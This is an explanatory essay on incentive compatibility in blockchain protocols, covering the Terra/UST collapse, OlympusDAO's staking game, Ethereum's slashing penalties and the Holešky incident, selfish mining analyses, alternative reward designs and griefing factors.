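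On 7 May, two large depositors withdrew about 375 million UST from Anchor, and other large holders followed. Terraform Labs and an affiliated foundation spent about $2.5 billion, mostly in bitcoin, trying to support UST's price. On the evening of 9 May, the total value of LUNA fell to that of UST, and UST dropped to 75 cents.

By then it made sense for each holder to leave. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold 100 UST, and buyers will pay at most $120 for all the LUNA the two can obtain. If both leave, they get about $60 each. If only Ben leaves, he gets $100 and Ann has a claim on the remaining $20, so Ann should leave if she expects Ben to. Both staying is also an equilibrium, because each keeps 100 UST and collects interest, but it lasts only while each trusts the other to stay. In the economist Harald Uhlig's model of the crash, each holder sells once the probability that the system will suspend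 conversions passes a personal threshold. Uhlig's estimates suggest most holders waited until that probability was rather high.

Between 7 and 13 May, users swapped 7.42 billion UST, then worth $4.65 billion, for LUNA. The supply of LUNA rose from less than 1 billion coins to 5.89 trillion, an average of nearly 800 new coins for each UST swapped. LUNA's price fell from $50 to a millionth of a dollar, and UST fell below 20 cents. Before the crash, Terra's coins had a combined market value of $50 billion.

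Small depositors lost the largest share of their money:

| Balance in Anchor before the run | Average loss |
|---|---|
| More than 10 million UST | 26% |
| 1 million to 10 million UST | 32% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 UST | 60% |
| Less than 1,000 UST | 76% |

The largest depositors had withdrawn almost everything by the end of 12 May. The smallest, on average, kept adding money until 10 May, perhaps hoping to buy UST cheaply before it recovered. Anyone could see the large withdrawals on the blockchain, but Liu and colleagues conclude that many small holders couldn't interpret them in time, or found it took too much effort.

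Few Anchor depositors used the swap to get out. At most 700 million of the 12 billion UST in Anchor was swapped, apparently because the fees rose with volume and nobody knew what the LUNA would sell for by the time it reached an exchange. The depositor that swapped the most was Alameda Research, a trading firm whose close ties to the exchange FTX probably made it easier to sell the LUNA. Most of the other big swappers were traders who bought UST at a discount and swapped it, as the designers had expected traders to do to restore UST's price.

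The argument for the rule assumed that swaps would not change LUNA's price, which was reasonable for one trader swapping a few thousand UST but not for all traders together swapping billions. An earlier recovery had hidden this problem. In May 2021, LUNA fell from $16 to $4 and UST lost its peg, then regained it, which many people took as proof that the mechanism worked. Liu and colleagues found that Terraform Labs itself had made nearly all the swaps and presumably kept the LUNA instead of selling it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that a trading firm, Jump Trading, had also bought more than 62 million UST to restore the peg.

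In April 2024 a New York jury found Terraform Labs and its co-founder Do Kwon liable for fraud in the commission's civil case. Kwon pleaded guilty to criminal charges in August 2025 and admitted concealing a trading firm's part in the 2021 recovery. So holders in 2022 were relying on a recovery that the mechanism had not achieved by itself.

### OlympusDAO: an equilibrium that depended on invented payoffs

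Olympus, a project on Ethereum, issued a coin called OHM. Holders could lock up their OHM ("stake" it) and receive newly created OHM as a reward. They could also sell other assets to the project's treasury in return for discounted OHM ("bond"), or simply sell their coins. Olympus promoted staking with a payoff table in which the best cell, where everyone stakes, gave each player 3 points. The pair "(3,3)" became a slogan, and many imitators copied the rules and the table. A two-player version appears in SLOHM's *The (3,3) Game Theory*, with A's payoff first in each cell:

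| | B stakes | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A stakes** | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
| **A sells** | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |

(SLOHM's page lists the numbers in the two mixed cells in the opposite order, which contradicts its own captions. The table above follows the captions, and the conclusion is the same either way.)

If B stakes, A gets 3 by staking and 1 by selling. If B sells, A gets −1 by staking and −3 by selling. Staking is therefore a dominant strategy, and both staking is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the best outcome for the group, unlike the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma.

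OHM traded above $1,000 in October 2021 and below $100 by February 2022, so stakers would have needed ten times as many coins to break even. Olympus was advertising a return of roughly 7,000 per cent a year, which increases a holding only about fourfold in four months. Someone who staked throughout would have lost more than half of their money.

The reasoning from the table is correct, but the payoffs don't describe the real choice. Olympus Doge's *Game Theory (3,3)*, another imitator's page, explains the points: staking pushes the price up by 2, selling pushes it down by 2, and the player who moves the price gets half the benefit. Each sale is a large part of a two-player market, but when there are thousands of holders, one person's sale hardly moves the price, so a seller gets nearly the full price and avoids any later fall.

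Small changes to the payoffs change the result. If a staker loses 5 points instead of 1 when the other player sells, A does better to sell when B sells, losing only 3. Everyone selling then becomes a second equilibrium, as in the run on Terra. If someone who sells while the other stakes also gains 4 points instead of 1, selling becomes the dominant strategy and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The slogan doesn't show which of these three games real holders were in, because that depends on what they expected to get for their coins.

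The 3 points for mutual staking also had to come from somewhere. According to OlympusDAO's documentation, the treasury creates coins for stakers at a set rate. If everybody stakes, all holdings grow in the same proportion, so nobody's share of the project increases. Any real gain has to come from outside, for instance from people who buy OHM or bonds.

Bond sales brought assets into the treasury, but they also diluted the stakers, because the project created one coin for itself for every coin it sold. Suppose there are 1,000 OHM and Ann holds 100. If the project sells 10 through bonds, the supply grows to 1,020 and Ann's share falls from 10 to 9.8 per cent, before any staking rewards. She benefits only if the buyers pay enough to make up for the dilution. Another project, OmenDAO, gives a further reason why the scheme was unstable: staking paid so well that it reduced demand for the bonds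 meant to finance it.

Terra's traders had the incentive that its designers described, and the trouble came when they acted on it together. Olympus never showed that staking was each holder's best choice, because its table assumed payoffs that would make it so.

### How Ethereum penalises validators

Ethereum's penalties are easier to analyse because the protocol sets them as a number of coins, regardless of the coin's price. Every epoch (6.4 minutes), each validator votes to link two checkpoints in the chain, called the source and the target. The source already has the support of validators holding two thirds of the locked ether, and the target is more recent. When successive checkpoints each get two-thirds support, the older blocks become final, and the software will no longer reverse them.

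Besides double proposals, the network slashes validators for casting two different votes for the same target epoch and for surround votes, which have an earlier source and a later target than another of the validator's votes. For example, a validator who has voted from epoch 11 to epoch 12 would be slashed for also voting from epoch 10 to epoch 13.

When a validator is slashed, the network immediately takes 1/4,096 of its balance, which is about 0.0078 ether for a validator with 32 ether, and begins to remove it. According to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, the remaining coins stay locked for about 36 days, during which the validator pays about 0.05 ether for votes it can no longer cast.

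Halfway through, on day 18, comes the correlation penalty. It depends on s, the share of all locked ether whose owners the network slashed in the 18 days before or after the offence. For a validator with balance B, it is roughly

B · min(1, 3s).

If 1 per cent of all locked ether is involved, each offender loses another 3 per cent of their balance. If a third or more is involved, they lose everything. The penalty grows because one validator voting twice has probably made a mistake, while a large group doing so at once may be attacking the network.

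These rules have applied since the Pectra upgrade of May 2025. Before that, the initial penalty was 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ether for a standard validator. Pectra also raised the maximum balance that counts from 32 to 2,048 ether. A validator of that size would have initially lost 64 ether under the old fraction, but now loses half an ether. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for the main network when EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) appeared in late November.

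A separate penalty, the inactivity leak, applies to validators who stop voting when the chain cannot finalise blocks. It starts after more than four epochs without finality and grows with time. eth2book's *Part 2*, an annotated guide to Ethereum's rules, approximates an absent validator's balance after t epochs as

B(t) = B₀ · e^(−t²/2α), with α = 2²⁴.

Because t is squared, the loss rises steeply with the length of the absence. An absent validator loses about 0.15 per cent of its balance in a day, 7 per cent in a week, 26 per cent in two weeks and 39 per cent in 18 days.

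The leak lets the chain finalize blocks again. Suppose validators with 40 per cent of the staked ether go offline. The remaining 60 per cent is less than the two thirds needed for finality. After about two weeks, the absent validators have lost a quarter of their stake, so they hold 30 ether for every 60 held by the others, who now have the required two thirds.

An ordinary validator gains nothing by voting twice, so even a small expected penalty satisfies the deterrence condition. Following the rules only requires running the recommended software, keeping it online and voting once per epoch. This reasoning assumes that the software does what its operator intends and that two thirds of the validators will not make the same mistake.

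### Holešky: two thirds of the validators back an invalid block

Both assumptions failed on 24 February 2025 on Holešky, a public network where Ethereum's developers tested upgrades using worthless coins. Shortly after they activated the Pectra upgrade there, three widely used programs for checking transactions (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) accepted an invalid block because all three had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits.

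Most validators ran one of the three, so a large majority, nearly 90 per cent according to EtherWorld, voted for the invalid block. These operators had installed standard software and let it vote, as the protocol prescribes. Their votes met the two-thirds requirement for a checkpoint, which drew in other validators too. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* describes how Lighthouse, a program that handles voting, got stuck because it ignores any block that doesn't build on the latest checkpoint with enough votes. Its developers had to add an option for rejecting a named block by hand.

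Immunity means that a limited number of faulty participants can't make compliant ones worse off, so it offers no protection when nine tenths of the network is faulty. The safest choice in this case was to stop taking part, and the Lighthouse team protected its own validators by switching them off before they could vote for the invalid chain.

The makers of the three programs quickly issued a fix, but it didn't bring the validators back. The last well-supported checkpoint on the valid chain was older than those the validators had since voted for on the invalid chain. A new vote on the valid chain would therefore start earlier and end later than one they had already cast, which is a surround vote. Validator software includes "slashing protection", which uses a record of past votes to avoid signing a conflicting one. This protection stopped operators from returning to the valid chain, while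 the inactivity leak penalised them for staying away.

On the main network, where coins have value, a 32-ether validator that returned alone would lose about 0.06 ether, far less than the 8 ether that the leak takes in two weeks. But one returning validator can't restore finality. With only a tenth of the ether on the valid chain, finality requires validators with more than half of all the ether to return. If the network slashed them all, the correlation penalty would take their entire deposits. Each validator would therefore lose the most when enough of them return to restore finality.

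On Holešky, developers could ask people to accept that cost. They first told validators to keep slashing protection on, then asked operators to switch it off at the same time on 28 February, so that enough validators would vote together to finalise an epoch, even though slashing would follow. Too few took part to reach the required two thirds (Beiko and Havel, 2025, *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*). The chain became final again only on 10 March, after two weeks of persuading operators one by one to join the correct chain. By then, so many validators were waiting to leave that the queue would have taken about a year and a half to clear, and the developers replaced Holešky with a new test network.

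Fear of slashing was only one cause of the delay. Computers had trouble finding others on the correct chain, and some ran out of memory because their software couldn't discard old data until blocks became final. Beiko and Havel mention one machine that used more than 300 gigabytes. Since the coins were worthless, the episode is weak evidence of how owners of real deposits would behave, except that they would have had more reason to hold back.

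In December 2025, the main network came near the threshold for the inactivity leak when a fault in Prysm, another voting program, left almost 30 per cent of validators offline at the worst point. Finality fails when one third are offline. This time there was no invalid chain to vote for, so operators could restart the program with a different setting, and the network recovered within hours.

### Slashed for running a second copy

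Operators on the main network have also caused their own losses. On 10 September 2025, the network slashed 40 validators that used SSV, a system that divides a validator's work among several computers. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traces 39 of the cases to Ankr, a company that runs validators for others. During maintenance, Ankr mistakenly started a second copy of validators that were already running. Each copy voted as the protocol prescribes, but the copies used the same keys and their votes differed, so each validator cast conflicting votes. Ankr shut them down within half an hour of the first alert, too late to prevent the slashing. SSV Labs ruled out its own system as the cause of the remaining case, also a double vote, but had not determined exactly what happened.

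CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported a loss of 0.3 ether for one of them. That is about 1 per cent of a 32-ether deposit, so "wipes" is an exaggeration, but it is several times what the current rules would take from a lone validator of that size. If each of Ankr's 40 validators held 32 ether, together they accounted for roughly 0.004 per cent of all locked ether, and the correlation penalty would have cost them only a few thousandths of an ether each. A company that ran 10 per cent of all validators and made the same mistake with all of them would lose 30 per cent of its deposits, or 9.6 ether per standard validator, though it would be no more dishonest than Ankr.

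Such events are rare. By June 2026, *Slashings*, a running count by the validator-tracking company Rated, listed 573 slashed validators in 151 events, on a network with roughly a million validators. It includes small clusters from around November 2025 and March 2026 but doesn't give their causes.

Slashing is rare, but honest operators still have to take precautions against it. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2022), in *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance*, point out that an operator who keeps a backup machine risks being slashed if both machines run at once. An operator without a backup avoids that risk but misses votes whenever the only machine breaks down. They warn that penalties may therefore lead careful operators to give up backups, or discourage people from becoming validators.

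## Coins, shares or value: what counts as a gain

An Ethereum operator can use coins to weigh the benefit of a backup machine against the risk of slashing. Bitcoin miners are harder to model because a miner can earn a larger share of the new coins while earning fewer coins. Researchers who count shares and researchers who count coins have therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether Bitcoin is incentive-compatible.

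### How selfish mining works

Honest miners follow Bitcoin's rules by building on the longest chain they know of and publishing every block immediately. If everyone does this and messages travel instantly, a miner with 40 per cent of the computing power produces 40 per cent of the blocks in the long run.

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) describes a deviation called selfish mining. A selfish miner keeps full solutions to publish later, whereas a pool saboteur throws them away.

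1. Ann finds a block and keeps it secret. She works on top of it while the others go on extending the last public block.
2. If the others find a block before Ann finds a second one, the two chains are equally long. Ann publishes her block immediately and hopes that some of the others will build on it.
3. If Ann finds a second block first, she is two ahead and continues in secret. She releases one old block for each block the others find, as long as that leaves her at least two ahead.
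4. When Ann is two ahead and the others find a block, she publishes everything. Her chain is now one block longer, so the rules tell everyone to switch to it, and the others' recent work earns nothing.

Ann's only risk is the tie in step 2. If she finds the next block, she gets the rewards for both her blocks. If another miner finds it on top of Ann's block, each side gets one reward. If another miner finds it on top of the rival block, Ann gets nothing and the others get two rewards.

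Let α be Ann's share of the computing power and γ the fraction of the other miners who build on her block in a tie. In Eyal and Sirer's analysis, selfish mining gives Ann more than her fair share of the blocks if α is below one half and

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

The table shows how much the result depends on γ. The last column comes from their revenue formula.

| Others who build on Ann's block in a tie | Selfish mining pays above | Ann's share of the blocks if she has 30% of the power |
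|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 27.3% |
| Half | 25% | 32.7% |
| All | 0% | 38.1% |

Eyal and Sirer thought the last row was close to the truth. Under Bitcoin's rules, miners facing a tie stay with the block they heard of first, so Ann could fill the network with machines that don't mine but pass on her blocks quickly and ignore everyone else's. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random in a tie, which would raise the threshold to 25 per cent, though some pools were already larger than that in 2013.

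The formula covers only this one strategy, and a better one might be profitable for a smaller miner. In *Blockchain Mining Games*, Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2016) prove limits that hold for every strategy in two simpler games. In one, miners publish their blocks immediately but may build on any existing block. Honest mining is an equilibrium there if no miner has more than 36.1 per cent of the power, and it stops being one somewhere below 45.5 per cent. Building on an older block is usually a poor choice because a miner with a third of the power who ignores the newest block has only a one-in-four chance of ever overtaking the chain that contains it.

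In the other game, miners can also withhold blocks, but everyone learns immediately that a withheld block exists, though nobody else can build on it. Honest mining is an equilibrium there if no miner has more than 30.8 per cent of the mining power. No real blockchain announces secret blocks, but this makes no difference to the result, because the equilibrium test assumes that the other miners follow the honest rules and so wouldn't react to the announcement. In this game the honest miners also stay on their own branch in a tie, as in the first row of the table. The exact threshold for that row must therefore lie between 30.8 and 33.3 per cent, and a computer search by Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar puts it a little below 33.

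### A larger share of fewer coins

All these thresholds measure a miner's payoff as their share of the blocks in the chain. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, instead count coins per unit of time, and prove that no strategy earns more than honest mining as long as the difficulty of the puzzle stays the same. This is because Ann's machines find blocks at the same rate whatever she does with them afterwards. She can't collect rewards for more blocks than she finds, and if she follows the protocol, she collects the reward for every one of them.

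Bitcoin's software resets the mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks. It counts only the blocks in the chain, so when selfish mining wastes blocks, the software underestimates the network's computing power and makes the puzzle easier.

Suppose Ann has 40 per cent of the power, nobody builds on her block in a tie, and each block pays 3.125 coins. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formulas give these averages:

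| | Everyone complies | Ann withholds, before the adjustment | Ann withholds, after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks added per day | 144 | 101.5 | 144 |
| Ann's share of them | 40% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Ann's coins per day | 180 | 153 | 218 |
| Other miners' coins per day | 270 | 164 | 232 |

Ann's share rises as soon as she starts withholding, but her income at first falls by 15 per cent. Because the chain is growing more slowly, the adjustment comes after about 20 days instead of 14, and by then she has earned about 530 fewer coins than she would have by complying. After that she earns 38 more a day, so she needs another 14 days to catch up. A miner who wants the largest share would start withholding at once, but one who wants the most coins and plans to sell the machines within a month would comply.

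Smaller miners take longer to break even. A miner with 10 per cent of the computing power needs about ten weeks, even if 90 per cent of the others build on the miner's block in every tie. A miner with 1 per cent of the power needs nearly two years, even with 99 per cent support. These figures assume that everyone's computing power stays constant, but other miners might switch off some machines if their income suddenly dropped by more than a third.

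As a remedy, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose counting abandoned blocks when adjusting the difficulty. Ann would then stay in the middle column of the table for as long as she kept withholding, with 48.4 per cent of the blocks and 153 coins a day. With this change to Bitcoin, a miner who wanted to maximise coins would have no reason to withhold, but a miner who cared only about their share still would.

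Mueller-Frank and colleagues defend counting a miner's share of blocks by arguing that the number of coins per block is arbitrary, since a protocol change could rescale it just as a stock split changes the number of a company's shares without making anyone richer. That justifies ignoring the overall scale of rewards, but not a temporary slowdown. In Ann's first 20 days, the network creates about 2,600 fewer coins than it otherwise would, roughly 0.01 per cent of all bitcoins. This is far too little to make her remaining coins noticeably more valuable, so she is poorer. A better reason for counting shares is that the difficulty adjustments bring the chain back to about one block every ten minutes. Over the years, a miner's share of the blocks then determines how many coins they earn, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the payoff of a patient miner who wants as many coins as possible.

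### Costs and prices

Subtracting costs doesn't change which strategy is better, because Ann's machines run at full capacity whether she publishes her blocks or hides them. But if her electricity and other costs are worth 160 coins a day, complying earns her a profit of 20 coins a day, while withholding loses her about 7 a day for 20 days and then earns her 58 a day. She could go bankrupt before withholding paid off.

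Costs matter more for deviations that involve switching machines off. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco point out that a miner can also lower Bitcoin's difficulty by moving machines to another currency that uses the same puzzle, and return once mining Bitcoin is easier. The advantage lasts only until the next difficulty adjustment, and a model that fixes everyone's computing power can't represent it.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco assume that the price of the coin doesn't depend on what miners do. But suppose users notice the abandoned blocks and the price falls. After the difficulty adjustment Ann earns 21 per cent more coins, so her income rises only if the price falls by less than about 17 per cent. If she also owns 100,000 coins, a 1 per cent fall costs her the value of 1,000 coins, about four weeks of her extra income. A miner who rents machines and sells every coin the same day has much less to lose,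 and one who has bet on the price falling might welcome it.

How far the price would fall depends on where selfish mining leads. Eyal and Sirer expected miners to join a successful selfish pool for the higher pay until it controlled a majority. They thought the coin might still keep some value, since the pool would own a lot of coins and want to keep users, but that many users might leave. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco doubt that the pool would get that far. Miners can join only if they know about it, and once everyone knows, the others are very likely to take countermeasures.

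Mueller-Frank and colleagues note that observers have seen little selfish mining on Bitcoin in more than sixteen years. Miners may be worried that an attack would lower the price, or no pool may be large or patient enough to try one. The evidence of attacks is stronger for smaller currencies. Li, Campajola and Tessone (2024) found statistical evidence consistent with selfish mining on several blockchains, most clearly Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a mining pool called Qubic attacked Monero, repeatedly causing its network to discard recent blocks.

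### The same protocol under different payoffs

Kiayias and Stouka apply one definition to several payoffs and show that much of the disagreement about Bitcoin comes from researchers measuring different payoffs. The table combines their theorems with earlier results to show the largest coalition, out of n participants with equal power, that can't gain noticeably by deviating.

| | Coins, with or without costs | Share of all rewards |
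|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin with fixed difficulty | n − 1 | fails |
| Bitcoin with adjustable difficulty | fails | fails |
| FruitChains | n − 1 | fewer than n/2 |

The second row describes Bitcoin as used in practice, which fails under both payoffs. The positive result in the first row assumes that the puzzle's difficulty is fixed, as do the results for FruitChains. All the positive results assume that the coalition decides at the start who its members are and how much it will spend in each round.

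The FruitChains protocol separates miners' rewards from the race to extend the chain. Miners look for ordinary blocks and, with the same computations, for "fruits", which are solutions to an easier version of the puzzle. The protocol rewards miners for their fruits. Any sufficiently recent fruit can go into a later block, so if Ann displaces Ben's block, the next honest miner can still record Ben's fruits, and Ben still gets his reward. However, Aumayr and colleagues estimate that this guarantee requires miners to wait for days before their rewards become final.

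### From fair rewards to incentive compatibility

Aumayr and colleagues also give a general argument, adapted from the one for FruitChains, that a protocol with approximately fair rewards is approximately incentive-compatible. Rewards are δ-fair if every group of miners receives a share of the rewards equal to its share of the power, give or take a fraction δ, over any sufficiently long stretch of the chain and whatever the other miners do.

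When δ is 5 per cent, a coalition with 40 per cent of the power gets at least 38 per cent of the rewards if it complies and at most 42 per cent if it deviates. Deviating therefore raises its income by at most 42/38 − 1, or about 10.5 per cent. For any δ below 0.3, the gain is at most 3δ.

The argument requires fairness to limit what a coalition can take as well as what it can lose, but Aumayr and colleagues' formal definition only guarantees honest miners a minimum. The difference is large for a small coalition. If the coalition has 10 per cent of the power and δ is 5 per cent, the honest 90 per cent receive at least 85.5 per cent of the rewards, which could leave the coalition with 14.5 per cent. If it had complied, it might have received as little as 9.5 per cent. A designer can narrow this gap by making δ smaller, but the fairness guarantee then applies only to longer stretches of the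 chain.

The theorem also assumes that total rewards are fixed. A larger share then always means more coins, so it doesn't matter which of the two counts as the payoff. For Bitcoin, that choice determines whether the protocol is incentive compatible.

Aumayr and colleagues' own design, FairChain, is meant to be practical as well as fair. Blocks record the hashes that narrowly miss the difficulty target, and the protocol divides the reward for each position in the chain among everyone who worked on it, in proportion to their work. With a wait of six blocks, a miner needs more than 38 per cent of the mining power to get more than a fair share of rewards, even with the best strategy. Under Bitcoin's rules, the best strategy would earn a miner with 38 per cent over half of all rewards. One live blockchain has adopted FairChain's reward rule.

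### Inertial mining

A protocol can also discourage withholding without changing the rewards, by changing how miners react to a rival chain. In inertial mining, which Mueller-Frank and colleagues published in April 2026, miners keep extending their current branch and switch only to a rival that is longer by at least a set number of blocks, I.

Suppose I is 10. Ann has two secret blocks and publishes them when the others find one. Under Bitcoin's current rules, everyone would switch to her chain because it is one block longer. Under inertial mining, they ignore her chain, and Ann must either give up her two blocks or keep mining alone until she is ten ahead. If she starts level with the others and has 30 per cent of the power, her chance of ever getting ten ahead is about 1 in 4,800. With 45 per cent it is about 13 per cent, so I has to be larger when the biggest miner has close to half the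 power.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues' equilibrium result holds for any large enough I, provided every miner has less than half of the power. The payoff is the miner's long-run share of the longest chain. The proof covers every possible deviation, not only selfish mining. It assigns each honest block that drops out of the chain to one of the deviator's blocks that displaced it, and shows that a withheld block does not, on average, displace enough honest blocks to make up for the risk of being lost itself.

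If the difficulty adjusts as it does in Bitcoin, the result should also hold for a patient miner who maximises coins, whose long-run income depends on the same share. The result doesn't cover a miner who switches machines off and on, because the model fixes every miner's power.

The paper doesn't calculate how large I has to be, though its authors conjecture that a practical value would do unless the largest miner's share is extremely close to one half. The model also leaves out network failures. If a broken connection splits the miners into two groups, each group will build its own branch. When the connection returns, each group will keep building on its own branch until one branch is I blocks longer, which could take a long time if the groups are about the same size. Mueller-Frank and colleagues suggest letting miners choose at random when the branches are only one block long, as they are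 after most failures.

Inertial mining fails if one miner has more than half of the power. Suppose Ann has 55 per cent. If she ignores everyone else's blocks and extends only her own, she gains on average one block on the others for every ten that the network finds. She will be ten blocks ahead after about 17 hours on average, and the others will switch to her chain. By repeating this, she can end up with practically every block. Raising the required lead I only delays her. No other rule for choosing between branches would help, because Ann can guarantee herself the whole chain by mining alone and must therefore get it in every equilibrium.

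That conclusion depends on a payoff that ignores the price. Ann's best outcome is to own 100 per cent of the blocks, even if nobody wants the coins any more. The same payoff also allows a strange equilibrium in which each miner extends only their own blocks and ignores everyone else's. The largest miner, who might have only 20 per cent of the power, eventually owns the whole longest chain. No other miner can do better by changing strategy alone, because nobody else will build on their blocks. Mueller-Frank and colleagues dismiss this equilibrium as unrealistic, since the others would leave and the currency would probably collapse, but neither event affects the payoff in their model.

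### The case for not trying

Keller and Böhme (2022), in *Parallel Proof-of-Work with Concrete Bounds*, conclude that designers shouldn't rely on incentive compatibility at all. They know of no analysis that deals convincingly with rewards outside the system. The usual models take the amount of computing power as given, but miners decide how much to supply by comparing the coin's value with what they could earn elsewhere. Results that find Bitcoin incentive compatible rest on strong assumptions, such as a constant exchange rate. Nobody can list everything a miner might do or every bribe someone might offer. Blockchains also run for a long time, and the "folk theorem" of game theory predicts that long repeated games have many equilibria, including some in which people don't follow the protocol.

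Their own protocol pays miners only to encourage them to take part. Miners find 51 small puzzle solutions for each block instead of one large one, which makes the race depend much less on luck. If an attacker has a quarter of the power and messages arrive within two seconds, the chance that participants end up disagreeing about a block is at most 2.2 in 10,000 after about ten minutes. The proof of this bound doesn't cover participants' incentives.

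Like Nakamoto's calculation, the proof assumes that the other miners comply, but it doesn't show that they have an incentive to. Keller and Böhme do check one restricted case, in which the payoff is a share of the rewards. A miner who withholds puzzle solutions wins the right to propose a block about 1.3 times as often as their power would suggest, but fewer of their solutions count, so withholding loses money if the protocol pays per solution. Keller and Böhme say this result adds little to the protocol's security.

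Their objections are convincing against anyone who calls a protocol incentive-compatible without specifying a payoff, but weaker against a result for a specified payoff. Eyal and Sirer's model leaves out prices, bribes and everything else outside the system, yet they used it to find a weakness in Bitcoin's rules that miners on other blockchains appear to have exploited.

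## Participants who always comply and participants who want to cause harm

Models that count coins or shares assume that participants care only about their own holdings. Avarikioti and colleagues mention two payoffs that drop this assumption, one for participants who follow the protocol however much they lose by doing so, and one for participants who gain when someone else loses.

### Complying at any price

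The first payoff is infinite for complying and zero for anything else, so the test for incentive compatibility becomes ∞ ≥ 0. The half-burning protocol passes, and so would a protocol that required Ann to send all her coins to a stranger, even with no deposit to enforce this. If everybody has this payoff, every protocol is incentive-compatible, so proving that a particular protocol is incentive-compatible gives no information about it.

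It is more useful to assume that people have a finite preference for complying. Suppose Ann would give up h coins to avoid changing her software, because changing it takes time and might introduce a bug. She then complies as long as the best deviation gains her less than h. If a deviation adds 0.2 per cent to a miner's income, someone earning $100 a month gains 20 cents and will probably leave the software alone. A pool earning $10 million a month gains $20,000, enough to pay a programmer. Assuming that people always comply is therefore reasonable when their stakes are small and the standard software complies by default. It becomes less reasonable once somebody offers a modified version that anyone can install.

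Defaults have strongly influenced Bitcoin. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, model miners who choose only which branch to extend and can't withhold blocks. Any rule under which miners build on the block they just added is an equilibrium if all miners follow it, and there are infinitely many such rules. Kroll and colleagues suggest that miners settled on the longest chain because the original software did.

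Neither payoff fully explains what some miners did in March 2013, when Bitcoin's chain split in two because version 0.7 of the software rejected a block that version 0.8 accepted. These miners went back to version 0.7 so that the shorter branch would overtake the longer one, and the rewards on the longer branch were lost. Miners who always complied would have stayed on the longest chain their software accepted, and miners counting only that day's coins would have had little reason to abandon their own blocks. Those who switched gave up coins to end the split, though they also owned machines whose value depended on the currency.

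A model with participants who always comply is more informative when it also includes other kinds of participants, because we can still learn something about the others from its results. Avarikioti and colleagues, for instance, estimate that small miners who consider only the current block, and so ignore bribes, hold about 2 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power.

### Gaining from another participant's loss

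Suppose Ann would give up w coins to make Ben lose one. If a deviation brings her G coins and costs Ben L, it is worth G + wL to her, and the condition for deterrence becomes

pD > G + wL.

Suppose Ann can deviate in a way that gains her nothing and costs Ben 30 coins, with a 90 per cent chance of losing her 100-coin deposit. Her expected penalty is 90 coins, which deters her if w, the weight she puts on each coin Ben loses, is below 3. A deposit of 1,000 coins deters her if w is below 30. For any fixed deposit, an adversary with a large enough w will still deviate.

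A small change to the half-burning protocol makes it vulnerable to much less malicious participants. Ten participants again lock 100 coins each, but now all ten must sign. If they do, each gets 50 coins back. If anyone refuses, the contract destroys all 1,000 coins.

Like the original, this protocol is incentive-compatible for coin maximisers. If the other nine sign, Ann ends up with 50 coins by signing and nothing by refusing. If anyone else refuses, she ends up with nothing either way. Refusing is therefore never better for her and sometimes worse, and coalitions can't gain by it either.

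Suppose one of the ten is an adversary. An adversary who refuses loses 50 coins and makes the other nine lose the 450 they would have received. The ratio of the victims' losses to the attacker's is called the griefing factor, and here it is 9. In the original protocol it was 0, because refusing hurt only the person who refused.

Suppose a participant would pay up to w coins to make someone else lose one. An attack is worthwhile for them when w is greater than 1/g, where g is the griefing factor. In the all-must-sign version, anyone whose w is above 1/9 will refuse to sign. With 1,000 participants, the threshold falls to 1/999.

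A high griefing factor also encourages extortion. Ann could demand 20 coins from each of the others and threaten to refuse to sign unless they pay. The threat isn't credible if she is a coin maximiser, because refusing would cost her 50 coins. It becomes credible if she first enters a contract under which she would lose more than 50 coins by signing without being paid.

*An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* traces the word "griefing" to video games, where a "griefer" spoils the game for others without benefiting from it. Researchers usually model such people by including the wish to do harm in their payoffs, which means guessing how strong that wish is (w). The griefing factor doesn't require this guess because it measures what each side loses in an attack, not who would want to carry it out.

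### Griefing factors in Ethereum's design

In *Discouragement Attacks*, Buterin (2018) uses griefing factors to study attackers who drive out other validators by making their work unprofitable. Suppose 100 validators share 100 coins a day, and each earns its coin only if its vote gets into a block. An attacker with 51 validators can leave out everyone else's votes. The victims then earn nothing, while the attacker still earns 51 coins and so loses nothing, which makes the griefing factor infinite. Once the victims have left, the attacker collects all 100 coins. It could then withdraw nearly all of its locked coins and use the few that remain to reverse payments at very little cost.

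One remedy is to reduce everyone's reward in proportion to the missing votes. Suppose the attacker has 50 validators, which Buterin assumes for simplicity is enough to censor others, and censors 10 of the rest. Only 90 votes arrive, so each counted validator earns 0.9 coins. The attacker loses 5 coins, the 10 censored validators lose 10 and the remaining 40 lose 4, which makes the griefing factor 14/5, or 2.8. It approaches 3 for very small attacks and falls to 2 when the attacker censors everyone else.

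This remedy has a drawback. Under the first rule, validators who went offline hurt only themselves. Under the second, someone who switches off 10 of the 100 validators loses 10 coins and costs the others 9. The second rule stops a majority from doing harm for free, but it lets a minority harm the others if it accepts a loss of its own. An accidental outage can cause the same harm.

Ethereum reduces rewards as more votes go missing. *The Triangle of Harm* (Buterin, 2019) describes the aim of Ethereum's proof-of-stake design as limiting the ratio of the victims' harm to the attacker's cost in every category of attack. The design penalises both voters and block producers, which makes sense because a missing vote looks the same whether the voter was offline or a block producer ignored the vote.

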